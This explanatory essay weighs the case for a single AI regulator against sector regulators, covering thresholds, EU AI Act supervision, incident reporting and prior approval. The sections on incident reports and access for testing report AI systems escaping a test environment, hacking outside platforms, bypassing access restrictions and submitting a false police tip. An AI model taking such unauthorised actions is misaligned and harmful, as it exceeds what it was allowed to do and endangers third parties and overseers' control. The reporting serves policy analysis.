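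Sector regulators sometimes regulate companies further up the supply chain. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, registered an industry standard in June 2024 that covers some generative AI services and the platforms that distribute open-source models. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the standard requires measures such as risk assessments and efforts to prevent users from generating illegal material. The commissioner did not need an AI act to do this. But the standard deals with the worst kinds of content, such as child sexual exploitation and terrorist material, and does not cover biased lending or unsafe medical advice.

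ASIC agreed with much of the case for guardrails. It supported duties that apply before harm occurs and wanted them to cover all general-purpose models, but it preferred to leave enforcement with existing regulators. It also thought a framework law would be more consistent than separate amendments. It expected that adding another regulator would blur the boundaries between regulators, require companies to work out how several regimes applied to them, and leave consumers not knowing where to seek redress.

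A single AI regulator could make it harder for people to know where to complain, for example when a bank uses software to refuse a woman a loan. Australian lenders must already have an internal complaints procedure and belong to an external complaints scheme, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. The guardrail on challenging AI decisions would have required a complaints process too. If the AI regulator supervised that process, the woman would have to know whether her problem was with the software or with the lending decision, and she would have no way of finding out. The bank could also tell each regulator that the matter belonged to the other.

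A new AI rule that is less strict than an existing law can also give companies an argument for doing less than that law requires. ASIC, for example, was concerned that a "best efforts" standard for informing people about AI might weaken the stricter law against false or misleading statements about financial services. The department had used that wording only for making AI-generated content detectable, so the conflict may have been smaller than it looked.

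These objections apply to deployers in sectors that already have a capable regulator. They are much weaker against a regulator for developers, because few existing bodies supervise the making of general-purpose models and there would be less overlap. ASIC accepted that existing regulators would struggle to enforce guardrails along the whole supply chain, and that an AI act with its own regulator "would likely cure these limitations". This admission is more persuasive than ASIC's general preference for existing regulators, because regulators seldom argue for a body that might take over part of their work. The proposal is therefore strongest if the AI regulator supervises developers and most deployers stay with the regulators that already know their industries.

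### Powers before release and the "shadow legislator"

The three British regulators who appeared before Parliament in February 2026 had no veto over new AI products. The Joint Committee on Human Rights later concluded that UK regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view about the most capable models. It listed ten gaps in British law, including no right of access to models, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no power to halt deployment. Medical devices are an exception because regulators can control them before they go on sale, whether or not they contain AI.

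The premise about timing is sound, at least for the UK, but the main objection is to what a regulator might do with such powers. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets and limited government, has warned that an AI regulator with authority over the whole economy would become a "shadow legislator". A medicines regulator can refuse to approve a drug, but its decisions concern medicines, whereas AI is used in hiring, lending, teaching, policing and much else. A single body that sets the conditions for releasing AI would also make policy in all of those fields, and voters could not remove it.

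Parts of the British proposal give this objection some support. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said that the regulator should "set policy" as well as monitor and enforce. Rijo reported that the committee also wants Parliament to legislate in broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, because codes are quicker to update than acts. This is sensible for a technology that changes every few months, but it means the codes would contain many of the decisions that matter most to companies and the public.

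If the law required prior approval for any system that posed a high risk to human rights, someone would have to decide whether software that marks school essays qualified. If it did, the regulator would have to decide how much error is acceptable in a child's grade. That is a question about education, and the education ministry might reasonably object to an AI regulator answering it.

Existing regulators also have to turn general laws into detailed requirements, so relying on them does not remove the problem. The UK's data protection regulator is already deciding how far filters can substitute for deleting someone's data from a model. But when several regulators do this work, each one's mistakes stay within its own field, for which it already answers to Parliament.

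R Street's objection is most convincing against a regulator that can set conditions on any use of AI anywhere. A narrower remit would answer much of it. If Parliament listed the high-risk uses itself, the regulator would have less policy to make. A regulator limited to the dangers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would have no reason to decide how teachers mark essays. Its decisions about those models would still affect the whole economy, but so do the decisions of a nuclear safety regulator, and few people think that is a reason not to have one.

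### Scarce skill and the view that every agency should be an AI agency

Some opponents of a single regulator argue that every agency should develop its own expertise in AI. They say that almost everything regulators oversee will soon involve AI, so a medicines regulator that does not understand it will be unable to do its ordinary work. A central body might make matters worse by giving other regulators an excuse not to learn about AI.

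Sector regulators already do a lot of work on AI. ASIC, for example, reviewed 23 financial firms and gathered information on more than 600 AI and advanced data analytics models that they were using or developing at the end of 2023. To judge whether a credit model is fair, its staff need to understand lending at least as well as they understand software. ASIC worried that an AI regulator would make poorer use of this kind of knowledge.

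Not every regulator can afford to build AI expertise. Ofcom can employ dozens of AI specialists, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has not risen since 2012. Governments can choose to give regulators more money, as the Productivity Commission would reply, but raising budgets does not by itself increase the number of people who know how to test a frontier model. If thirteen regulators compete for the same few experts, most will lose out, probably to AI companies as well as to each other.

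The "every agency" view and the case for pooling mostly concern different skills. Each regulator needs people who can tell when AI is causing a problem in its field and ask a company the right questions. One group can find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or measure how a model behaves across thousands of tests, and pass the results to regulators, so that each does not need its own team for this work. ASIC accepted that regulators would need some way to obtain relevant expertise whichever option the government chose.

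Pooling expertise does not require a regulator. Australia's safety institute is an attempt to share expertise without enforcement powers. The UK has been doing the same with its AI Security Institute, which depends on companies to give it access to their systems. If companies keep cooperating, the case for a regulator must rest on the gaps in remits and powers. If they stop, the experts will have fewer systems to examine, and pooling them will achieve little until someone can compel companies to provide access.

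### The Joint Committee's recommendation

The most detailed recent call for a single regulator in the UK came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. It began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with witnesses from universities, campaign groups, technology companies and regulators. Its September 2026 report contains 59 numbered findings, 20 of which Rijo counted as formal recommendations to the government.

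The committee found the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with particular harms, but none coordinates the rest, so people harmed by AI may have no way to get redress. This finding combines two problems with different remedies. A coordinator might be enough if regulators have adequate powers but are failing to work together. Better coordination will not help if some harms belong to no regulator, or if no regulator has the power to prevent them, and a body with its own powers is then needed. The committee's evidence on developers and on powers to act before release points to this second problem.

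The committee recommended a single, independent body established by law. In its own summary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights gave this body the following work:

- receiving concerns about the use of AI, as the central point of contact
- monitoring the harms and risks of AI
- writing codes of practice
- setting transparency requirements
- punishing companies that break the rules.

The regulator could also take systems off the market, according to Rijo. It would be part of a wider AI bill that would place light duties on low-risk uses such as shopping and planning social events. Companies would have to investigate the risks of high-risk systems when designing, developing or deploying them, and would need prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a starting point for the duty to investigate, with changes to suit the UK.

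The most far-reaching part of the bill would ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to escape human control. Applying this ban would be far harder than writing it, because somebody would have to judge whether a particular model could escape human control, possibly before the developer had finished training it. If Parliament wants such a ban, the case for a specialist body with access to models becomes much stronger.

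A central point of contact would also partly address ASIC's worry about confused consumers. The Uber Eats driver would not have needed to know which law or regulator applied. But unless the AI regulator had the power to settle his case, or a reliable way of sending it to a body that could, it would be one more organisation for him to contact.

Sobel said no country yet had an approach to AI regulation that was fit for purpose. He meant this as a reason to act, and it is a fair one, but it also means the committee had no example of a country where a single regulator had solved the problems it described.

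On 1 December, when the government's reply was more than two weeks overdue, the Open Rights Group published a letter to the Prime Minister from ten organisations. They asked for an AI bill and an independent oversight body with enough "capacity, power and resources" to hold companies to account, and took the government's silence as a sign that it was overlooking human rights. That may be so, but governments often answer committees late, and the delay alone is weak evidence of whether ministers will accept a regulator.

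### The committee that said no in 2020

Six years earlier, another British committee, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. Its chair, Lord Evans, said that the UK "does not need a new AI regulator" and that all regulators should adapt to the challenges of AI in their own sectors, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. That headline wrongly attributes the claim to MPs. The committee advises the government on ethics and is not a committee of Parliament, and Global Legal Post's *UK government advisory body rules out setting up an AI regulator* describes it correctly.

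The committee doubted that existing regulators could meet the challenges of AI without guidance from a central body, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*. It wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, to provide that guidance, and supported a plan to make the centre independent by law. The government never did so. It renamed the centre in 2024 but kept it within a ministry.

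The two committees disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because both wanted a central, independent body with a basis in law. The earlier committee wanted it to advise regulators, and the later one wants it to enforce rules as well.

They were also answering different questions. The 2020 committee examined standards in public services, where the deployer is a council, police force or ministry that already has many legal duties. General-purpose models were not yet in wide use, so the committee had less reason to worry about a developer whose product would be used in every sector. Its conclusion is still reasonable for many uses of AI by public bodies, but it is weak evidence about how to regulate the companies that now build frontier models.

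### The £3bn estimate

In 2023, the UK's Conservative government estimated that a central AI regulator would cost £3bn more in lost AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than its preferred approach of leaving AI to existing regulators. The estimate comes from the impact assessment for the white paper that set out that approach.

The two options compared differed in more than the number of regulators. The central regulator came with new legal requirements for AI systems, while the preferred approach would have given existing regulators a duty to take account of a set of principles, with some support from central government. Companies lose revenue when a requirement delays a product, raises its price or keeps it off the market, and they would lose much of it whichever body enforced the requirement. The £3bn figure therefore does not isolate the cost of having one regulator instead of thirteen. To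 isolate it, the government would have had to compare one regulator with several while keeping the duties the same.

The assessment also assumed in its baseline that the EU would adopt its AI Act as drafted in April 2021. That draft appeared before ChatGPT, and the EU later added rules for general-purpose models. British companies that sell in the EU have to follow its rules anyway, so the extra cost of British requirements depends on how closely they match the EU's. An AI regulator that accepted EU tests and paperwork would cost these companies much less than one that demanded its own.

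A loss of £3bn over ten years averages £300m a year. A UK government study estimated British companies' AI revenue at £10.6bn in 2022, so the annual loss would be just under 3% of the industry's revenue that year, and a smaller share as the industry grew. The cost matters, but it is not large enough to decide the case for or against a single regulator.

Lost revenue also overstates the loss to the country in one respect. A company that sells £1m less software also spends less on staff and computing, and some of those people and machines will do other useful work. If, for illustration, a fifth of the lost revenue would have been profit, the companies' owners would lose £600m over the decade, or £60m a year. Customers would also lose, because they would have fewer products to choose from or wait longer for them. The regulator would have to prevent enough harm each year to cover both losses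 and its own running costs.

Whether a regulator would justify its cost depends on the harms it could prevent. If it halved a 2% annual chance of a £1bn accident, it would save £10m a year on average, which would not justify a cost of £60m. If the accident would cost £10bn, the same reduction in risk would save £100m a year on average, and the regulator might be worth the money. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance of such an accident or for how much a regulator would reduce it, and the £3bn estimate doesn't provide either figure.

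## Which systems, companies and uses the regulator would cover

Whether an AI regulator prevents enough harm to justify its cost depends on what the law lets it regulate. A law can cover models, finished systems built from one or more models, uses of those systems, or companies. Whichever it covers, the law needs a threshold, meaning a test for which ones fall under the regulator's authority.

A modified version of the tool that ranks job applications is a good test case. Suppose a laboratory abroad makes the general-purpose model, and a local software firm builds the tool on it and sells the tool to a hospital, a bank and a police force.

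### Models

Most laws on advanced models apply above a set amount of computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that computing power is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that it closely tracks capability among models of the same type. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with revenue of $500m or more. New York and Illinois use the same number of operations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that number, 10²⁵, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

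By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of pieces of text it learns from. If the foreign laboratory trains a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text, it will use about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5×10¹³ = 9×10²⁵ operations, nine times the EU's threshold but just under the American one.

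This sum covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites estimates that this later stage takes 10% to 20% of the total. At 20%, the total is 9×10²⁵ ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1×10²⁶, which puts the model over the American threshold. A law therefore has to state whether the later stage counts, and whether failed training runs and the computing power used to generate artificial training data count too. Otherwise, a developer close to the threshold has an incentive to leave them out.

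A developer can also build a very capable model while staying well below the threshold. It can use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. New York's law at first covered distilled models, but the state removed that provision in March 2026. A developer can also let a modest model use more computing power on each answer, as OpenAI did in 2024 with o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below 10²⁶.

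A fixed threshold also covers too many models over time. No model on the market had passed 10²⁶ when the US government first used the figure in 2023. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed that figure by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A threshold based on capability would avoid both errors if anyone could measure capability reliably. The EU uses capability to adjust its compute threshold. A developer above 10²⁵ can try to show that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. But Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings them under regulation. They add that such capabilities are likely to appear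 during training, when they are hardest to assess. A capability threshold therefore works best if somebody other than the developer does the testing.

Even a crude threshold is better than a secret one, because developers cannot tell in advance whether they need permission if the threshold is secret. In August 2026, ARI (2026), an American policy group, wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

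### Systems and uses

The hiring tool is a finished system, and rules usually cover finished systems according to their purpose. The EU's AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk whatever model they contain. The software firm's description of its product therefore matters, because the firm could market the tool as a way to summarise CVs and mention the ranking feature only in passing. The act also lets a firm judge for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, as long as it records its reasons and registers the system. That may be reasonable for a program that only converts CVs to a standard format, but it relies on the firm's honesty.

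A law on hiring tools would also not apply to a manager who pastes fifty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five, because nobody sold the chatbot as a hiring tool. The law would apply to her if it covered the use of AI in hiring.

It is hard to set limits on which uses of AI a law covers. A Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs and services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it might apply to a small business that advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. But if a law covers only the final decision, an employer can avoid it by having a manager approve an AI tool's rejections without reading them. A better law would name the steps it covers, such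 as scoring, ranking and rejecting applicants.

Some uses are narrow enough to ban outright. Rijo reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to ban AI that infers people's emotions, which would rule out software that scores how enthusiastic applicants look in a video interview.

Rules on use reach the hospital, the bank and the police force, but not the software firm or the laboratory.

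### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the companies at the frontier. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1bn on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1bn figure is only an illustration. They argue that companies' spending changes more slowly than their models do, and is easier for legislators without technical training to understand.

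A law on companies can also deal with dangers that do not come from any single model. Spies might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a laboratory might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a frontier developer to a bank, where a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulating one product at a time makes more sense for medicines, because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

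The $1bn threshold would miss both the software firm in the hiring case and a developer that cheaply distilled somebody else's model. A large developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries, so the law would have to add up spending across the whole group. Without any spending threshold, the law would cover too many companies. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, points out that Walmart would count as an AI company if the term included every company that develops AI for its own use.

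### Frontier models only, or all high-risk uses

A regulator for frontier models would deal with few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. The regulator could concentrate its experts on them and would rarely interfere with a sector regulator.

A regulator that covered only frontier models would do very little for job applicants. In the hiring case, it would supervise only the foreign laboratory, and only for the gravest dangers. American frontier laws define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, according to Maldonado. Under that definition, a model that led employers to reject qualified women would fall outside the regulator's remit. The British government described the scope of its promised AI bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and a witness whose evidence was published by the UK Parliament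 complained that the bill would be likely to do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

A regulator for all high-risk uses would protect people applying for jobs, loans and school places, but it would have to oversee thousands of employers, lenders, schools and hospitals, many of which already have a regulator. Its staff could spend years reviewing recruitment software and miss a laboratory training a model that could write a computer worm.

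A parliament could cover both, beginning with frontier developers and adding particular uses that have no regulator, such as recruitment in the UK. Maldonado favours separate laws for frontier models and for uses, which would refer to each other where they overlap. The more uses the AI regulator takes on, the more it needs a rule for dividing cases between itself and sector regulators.

### Three rules for dividing cases

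Suppose the country in the hiring case has three sector regulators. The financial regulator requires banks to test any software they use for important decisions, including hiring. The health regulator checks that hospitals have enough qualified staff but has no rules on software. The police inspectorate can examine how forces recruit and publish its findings but cannot order a force to do anything. None of the three regulates software firms or AI laboratories. An equality regulator also covers discrimination by any employer.

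Under the first rule, the AI regulator acts only where no sector regulator has authority. Under the second, the AI law sets a baseline for everyone, but a sector's own law prevails if it protects people at least as well. Under the third, the law names a lead agency for each type of case, and other regulators assist it. Here the AI regulator leads on models and tools, and the equality regulator on hiring.

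| | Fill gaps only | Sector law prevails if it meets the baseline | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | AI regulator | AI regulator | AI regulator |
| The hiring tool | AI regulator | AI regulator | AI regulator |
| The hospital's use | Health regulator | AI regulator | Equality regulator |
| The bank's use | Financial regulator | Financial regulator | Equality regulator |
| The police force's use | Police inspectorate | AI regulator | Equality regulator |

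A regulator that only fills gaps avoids duplication, but this approach works badly for the hospital and the police force. Both already have a regulator with some authority over recruitment, yet neither regulator can make them test the tool. The AI regulator would cover them if a "gap" means that no equivalent duty exists, but not if it means that no regulator exists. Australia's plan to let strict sector laws take precedence was closer to the baseline rule. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources intended to start by mapping where existing laws already contained the guardrails.

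The baseline rule gives the hospital and the police force a new duty, and leaves the bank with a regulator that knows it. But somebody has to decide whether a sector's law is good enough, and whose interests it must protect. Financial rules on software may exist mainly to prevent losses to the bank and its customers, so even very strict rules could do nothing for an applicant whom the bank wrongly rejects.

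Suppose the tool marks down people who have taken career breaks, so it rejects many mothers. If the AI regulator only fills gaps, the complaints go to three sector regulators, which may all miss the pattern. Under the baseline rule, the AI regulator sees the complaints from the hospital and the police force, and can trace the fault to the tool or the model. If the equality regulator is the lead agency, it sees all three sets of complaints and can ask the AI regulator to examine the tool. That is the quickest way to find the cause, provided the lead agency can afford the work, and the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission might not.

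Responsibility can also shift when an organisation modifies a tool it uses. If the hospital retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions and this caused the fault, the hospital would have become a developer, and the AI regulator would have to treat it as one under any of the three rules.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act covers models, systems and uses, and divides supervision between the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and authorities in each member state. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, redrew the boundary. The AI Office alone supervises:

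- general-purpose models
- systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, or by another company in its group
- AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The second of these has exceptions, including certain systems provided by police forces and financial institutions, and products such as medical devices. National authorities supervise most other systems. They also supervise organisations that use AI, unless those organisations belong to the same group as the system's provider.

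In the hiring case, the AI Office would supervise the foreign laboratory's model, and a national authority would supervise the software firm's tool. The hospital, the bank and the police force would answer to national authorities. Under the act, financial supervisors oversee a bank's AI only where it is directly connected with financial services, so the same authority would normally oversee hiring at the bank and the hospital. Public bodies must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a commentary on the act. This would apply to a public hospital and a police force. A private bank would have to make the assessment for credit scoring but not for hiring.

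Oddly, this boundary means that if the laboratory bought the software firm, supervision of the tool would pass from the national authority to the AI Office, even if the tool itself did not change. The national authority would still supervise the hospital, but if it suspected that the tool broke the rules, it would have to ask the AI Office to look into it. The office would then have up to four months to say whether it would act.

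The EU has adopted a version of the baseline rule for some products. The Commission may relax particular requirements where product law gives equivalent protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases. The amendment also moved AI in machinery almost entirely into machinery law. Neither change affects hiring tools, which are on the high-risk list because of what they are used for.

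By early December 2026, only part of this system was in effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the AI Office's exclusive authority over systems since 2 August 2026. The duties on hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses were due to start on that same day, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will start in August 2028. In the hiring case, the laboratory therefore already has duties under the act, while most of the duties on the software firm and its customers have not started. After December 2027, the software firm could still sell an existing version of the tool to banks without meeting the new requirements, as long as it did not significantly change the design.

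The European Union attributed the delay mainly to missing technical standards and to national authorities being set up late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard under the act in October 2026. The AI Office was a single body inside an existing institution, but the rules on uses needed authorities in 27 countries and a long list of standards. Any country that plans to regulate all high-risk uses at once should expect a similar delay.

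Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had gained time without fixing a law that demands too much of high-risk systems. This is largely right for hiring tools, where the main change was the date. It is less fair to the rest of the amendment, which changed who supervises whom.

### A small country and a foreign developer

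The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. Any country can adopt the same rule, but whether a foreign laboratory complies depends largely on how much it would lose by leaving that country's market.

Suppose, with invented numbers, an AI laboratory makes a profit of £20m a year in a small country and £400m in a large market. Each requires its own tests, and each set of tests costs £25m a year. The laboratory will do the tests for the large market but leave the small country, where they would turn its profit into a £5m loss. If the small country accepted the large market's tests and required only £1m of extra paperwork, the laboratory would stay.

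Enforcement is also harder, because customers reach most AI models over the internet, where border officials cannot intercept them. That limits the use of one power the AI Now Institute considers a possible model for AI, which lets American officials detain suspect medicines at the border. A court could order internet providers to block the laboratory's service, as it can for websites at Ofcom's request, but people who had already downloaded a model could still use it. Australia's 2024 proposal would have required organisations to tell the Australian government about the training of advanced models with potentially dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to see how the government would have found out about training in California if the company did not report it.

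A small country has much more power over the people who buy AI. The hospital and the police force are public bodies, so the government can forbid them to buy a tool without test results for both the tool and its underlying model. The United States similarly requires cloud services to pass a certification process before they hold federal data. The financial regulator can hold the bank to the same rule on test results. The software firm would then have to get the results from the laboratory or build on a different model.

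This weak position is the main argument for adopting other countries' rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted to match emerging foreign standards where it could. It expected this to reduce costs for Australian exporters, attract foreign investment and discourage countries from competing to have the laxest rules.

Australia's experience also shows the risk of borrowing from other governments' rules, because it had no say when they changed. Its proposal drew on the EU's AI Act, a Canadian bill and an American executive order. Within two years of the proposal, the Canadian bill had lapsed, President Trump had revoked the order (in January 2025), and the EU had postponed its rules on high-risk uses.

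Foreign tests may also miss what matters locally. A hiring tool found fair in German tests may still rank Aboriginal applicants too low, which those tests would not have detected because they included no Aboriginal applicants. The department said in general terms that Australia should preserve its own needs and context, including the rights of Indigenous people over their data. The regulator could sensibly accept foreign tests of the model, which is the same everywhere, but require local tests of the hiring tool and of how the hospital, the bank and the police force use the model.

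## Powers to test, approve, stop and penalise

A regulator that accepts foreign tests still needs the power to demand the results and to act on bad ones. The EU is the best example of these powers in use. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Before then, the Office could not enforce those developers' duties.

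### Registration and disclosure

Registration means telling the regulator that a model or system exists. Disclosure means publishing or handing over facts about it, such as what it can do and how the developer tested it. Neither stops a release, but together they keep a regulator from first learning about a dangerous model from the news. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will.

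Registration requires only a name, a contact, an estimate of computing power and a short description, but the regulator cannot easily tell who has failed to register. Disclosure can also be truthful but useless. For example, a company might publish forty pages on its safety process without mentioning any test result that would make it hold a model back. Registration is still worth having because the regulator cannot test or stop a model it does not know about.

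### Incident reports

An incident report comes too late to prevent the first accident, but it may prevent later ones if the regulator warns other companies. Reporting depends on a clear definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting it, and a developer that notices when its systems misbehave.

A disclosure by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, shows how hard the definition is to write. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

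In the best-documented case, Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through the form there, claiming that it might have information. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and no detective received it. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

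Existing reporting laws would probably not have produced an earlier report. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law is mostly limited to similarly grave events. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of its cases as minimal, which seems fair for a false tip in a spam folder. But the tip was a useful warning, like a near miss between two aircraft. On another website, the same behaviour might have sent detectives after an innocent person. A law could cover such cases by defining an incident by what the model did, whatever the result. For example, it could include any unauthorised action on somebody else's computer system.

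A reporting deadline alone would not have helped much, because deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. A company that seldom reads its logs can report very late without breaking the rule. The law would also have to require developers to monitor what their systems do. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

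Because the disclosure was voluntary, Anthropic chose how much detail to give and judged the severity itself. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons for not publishing them, but a regulator could have been given the names in confidence and asked each organisation whether the impact really was minimal. Anthropic did brief the White House and notify the agencies concerned.

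A broad definition of an incident would bring in thousands of trivial reports, and heavy penalties would discourage companies from looking for incidents at all. American aviation has partly addressed the second problem by letting pilots report mistakes to NASA in confidence since 1976. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. An AI regulator could treat near misses in the same way and save its penalties for companies that hide them.

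### Access for testing

Without access to a model, a regulator has to rely on tests that the developer designed, ran and marked. Good testing requires access to the model and the developer's own results, and preferably to a version without safety filters, which shows what a criminal could do after defeating them. Britain's AI Security Institute gets access with the developer's consent. The EU's AI Office can require access, including to source code, if the information it has collected is insufficient or if it is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole.

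So far the office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives the date as 1 September and lists more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents developers in their dealings with the office.

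Two incidents over the summer led to more pointed requests. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. This is a small example of how powers of compulsion let a regulator demand more than companies volunteer. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that most of its duties concern models on the EU market, while the OpenAI incident began in a test.

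Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. A right to test models could not have made up for this failure of incident reporting, because the office would not have known what to look for.

Access also achieves little without staff to use it. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) doubted whether the US government's testing centre could keep up with developers, who had recently released six models in three months.

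### Inspection and continuous supervision

Inspectors look at the company as well as the model. They read logs, interview staff and check whether the company follows its own procedures. America's nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and an AI regulator could similarly station inspectors at the few companies that build frontier models.

This power is the most useful against dangers that arise before a release or between releases. The Hugging Face break-in and the false murder tip both happened while companies were testing their models, so a rule requiring permission to release a model would have prevented neither. An inspector might have asked why a test that sent a model to random web pages had no limit on submitting forms.

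Inspectors can miss things because a developer's systems produce far more records than anyone can read. Inspectors who work at a company for years may also come to share its views. Each outsider with access to a laboratory's secrets is another person spies could recruit or impersonate.

### Emergency orders

An emergency order stops something at once, before the regulator has finished investigating. It suits harm that is already spreading, such as criminals using an AI service to attack hospitals. The regulator would need evidence within hours and somebody on duty who could judge it.

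Officials who act on weak evidence may shut down a useful service unnecessarily, but waiting for better evidence may allow more hospitals to lose their records. A law can limit the harm from a mistaken shutdown by making every order expire after, say, 14 days unless the regulator justifies it in writing.

### Prior approval and its expected value

Prior approval is the only one of these powers that can prevent the first accident after release without relying on the developer's judgement, but it delays every release, including the safe ones.

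An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a release is worth £50m to society and has a 1% chance of causing £2bn of harm. Without a test, its expected value is £50m − 1% × £2bn = £30m. Suppose also that a regulator's test catches 80% of dangerous releases but wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and that a blocked release is worth nothing.

- A dangerous release passes the test with a probability of 1% × 20% = 0.2%. Society gains £50m and loses £2bn, so this possibility contributes 0.2% × −£1,950m = −£3.9m.
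- A safe release passes with a probability of 99% × 90% = 89.1%, which contributes 89.1% × £50m = £44.55m.

The expected value with the test is £40.65m, which is £10.65m more than without it. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if delay and administration cost less than that. If the £50m arrives evenly over two years, after which a newer model takes over, each month of delay costs up to about £2m. A one-month review is then easy to justify, but a five-month review would use up almost the whole gain.

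The general formula for the gain, before those costs, is:

p·c·(H − V) − (1 − p)·b·V

Here p is the probability that the release is dangerous, H is the harm it would then do and V is its value. The test catches a share c of dangerous releases and blocks a share b of safe ones. With the test described above, the gain is negative when H is below about £669m, so requiring approval would then do more harm than good even if it were instant and free. The table shows the gain in millions of pounds for other tests and amounts of harm.

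| Dangerous releases caught | Safe releases blocked | Harm of £500m | Harm of £2bn | Harm of £10bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | −1.35 | 10.65 | 74.65 |
| 50% | 10% | −2.70 | 4.80 | 44.80 |
| 80% | 30% | −11.25 | 0.75 | 64.75 |
| 50% | 30% | −12.60 | −5.10 | 34.90 |

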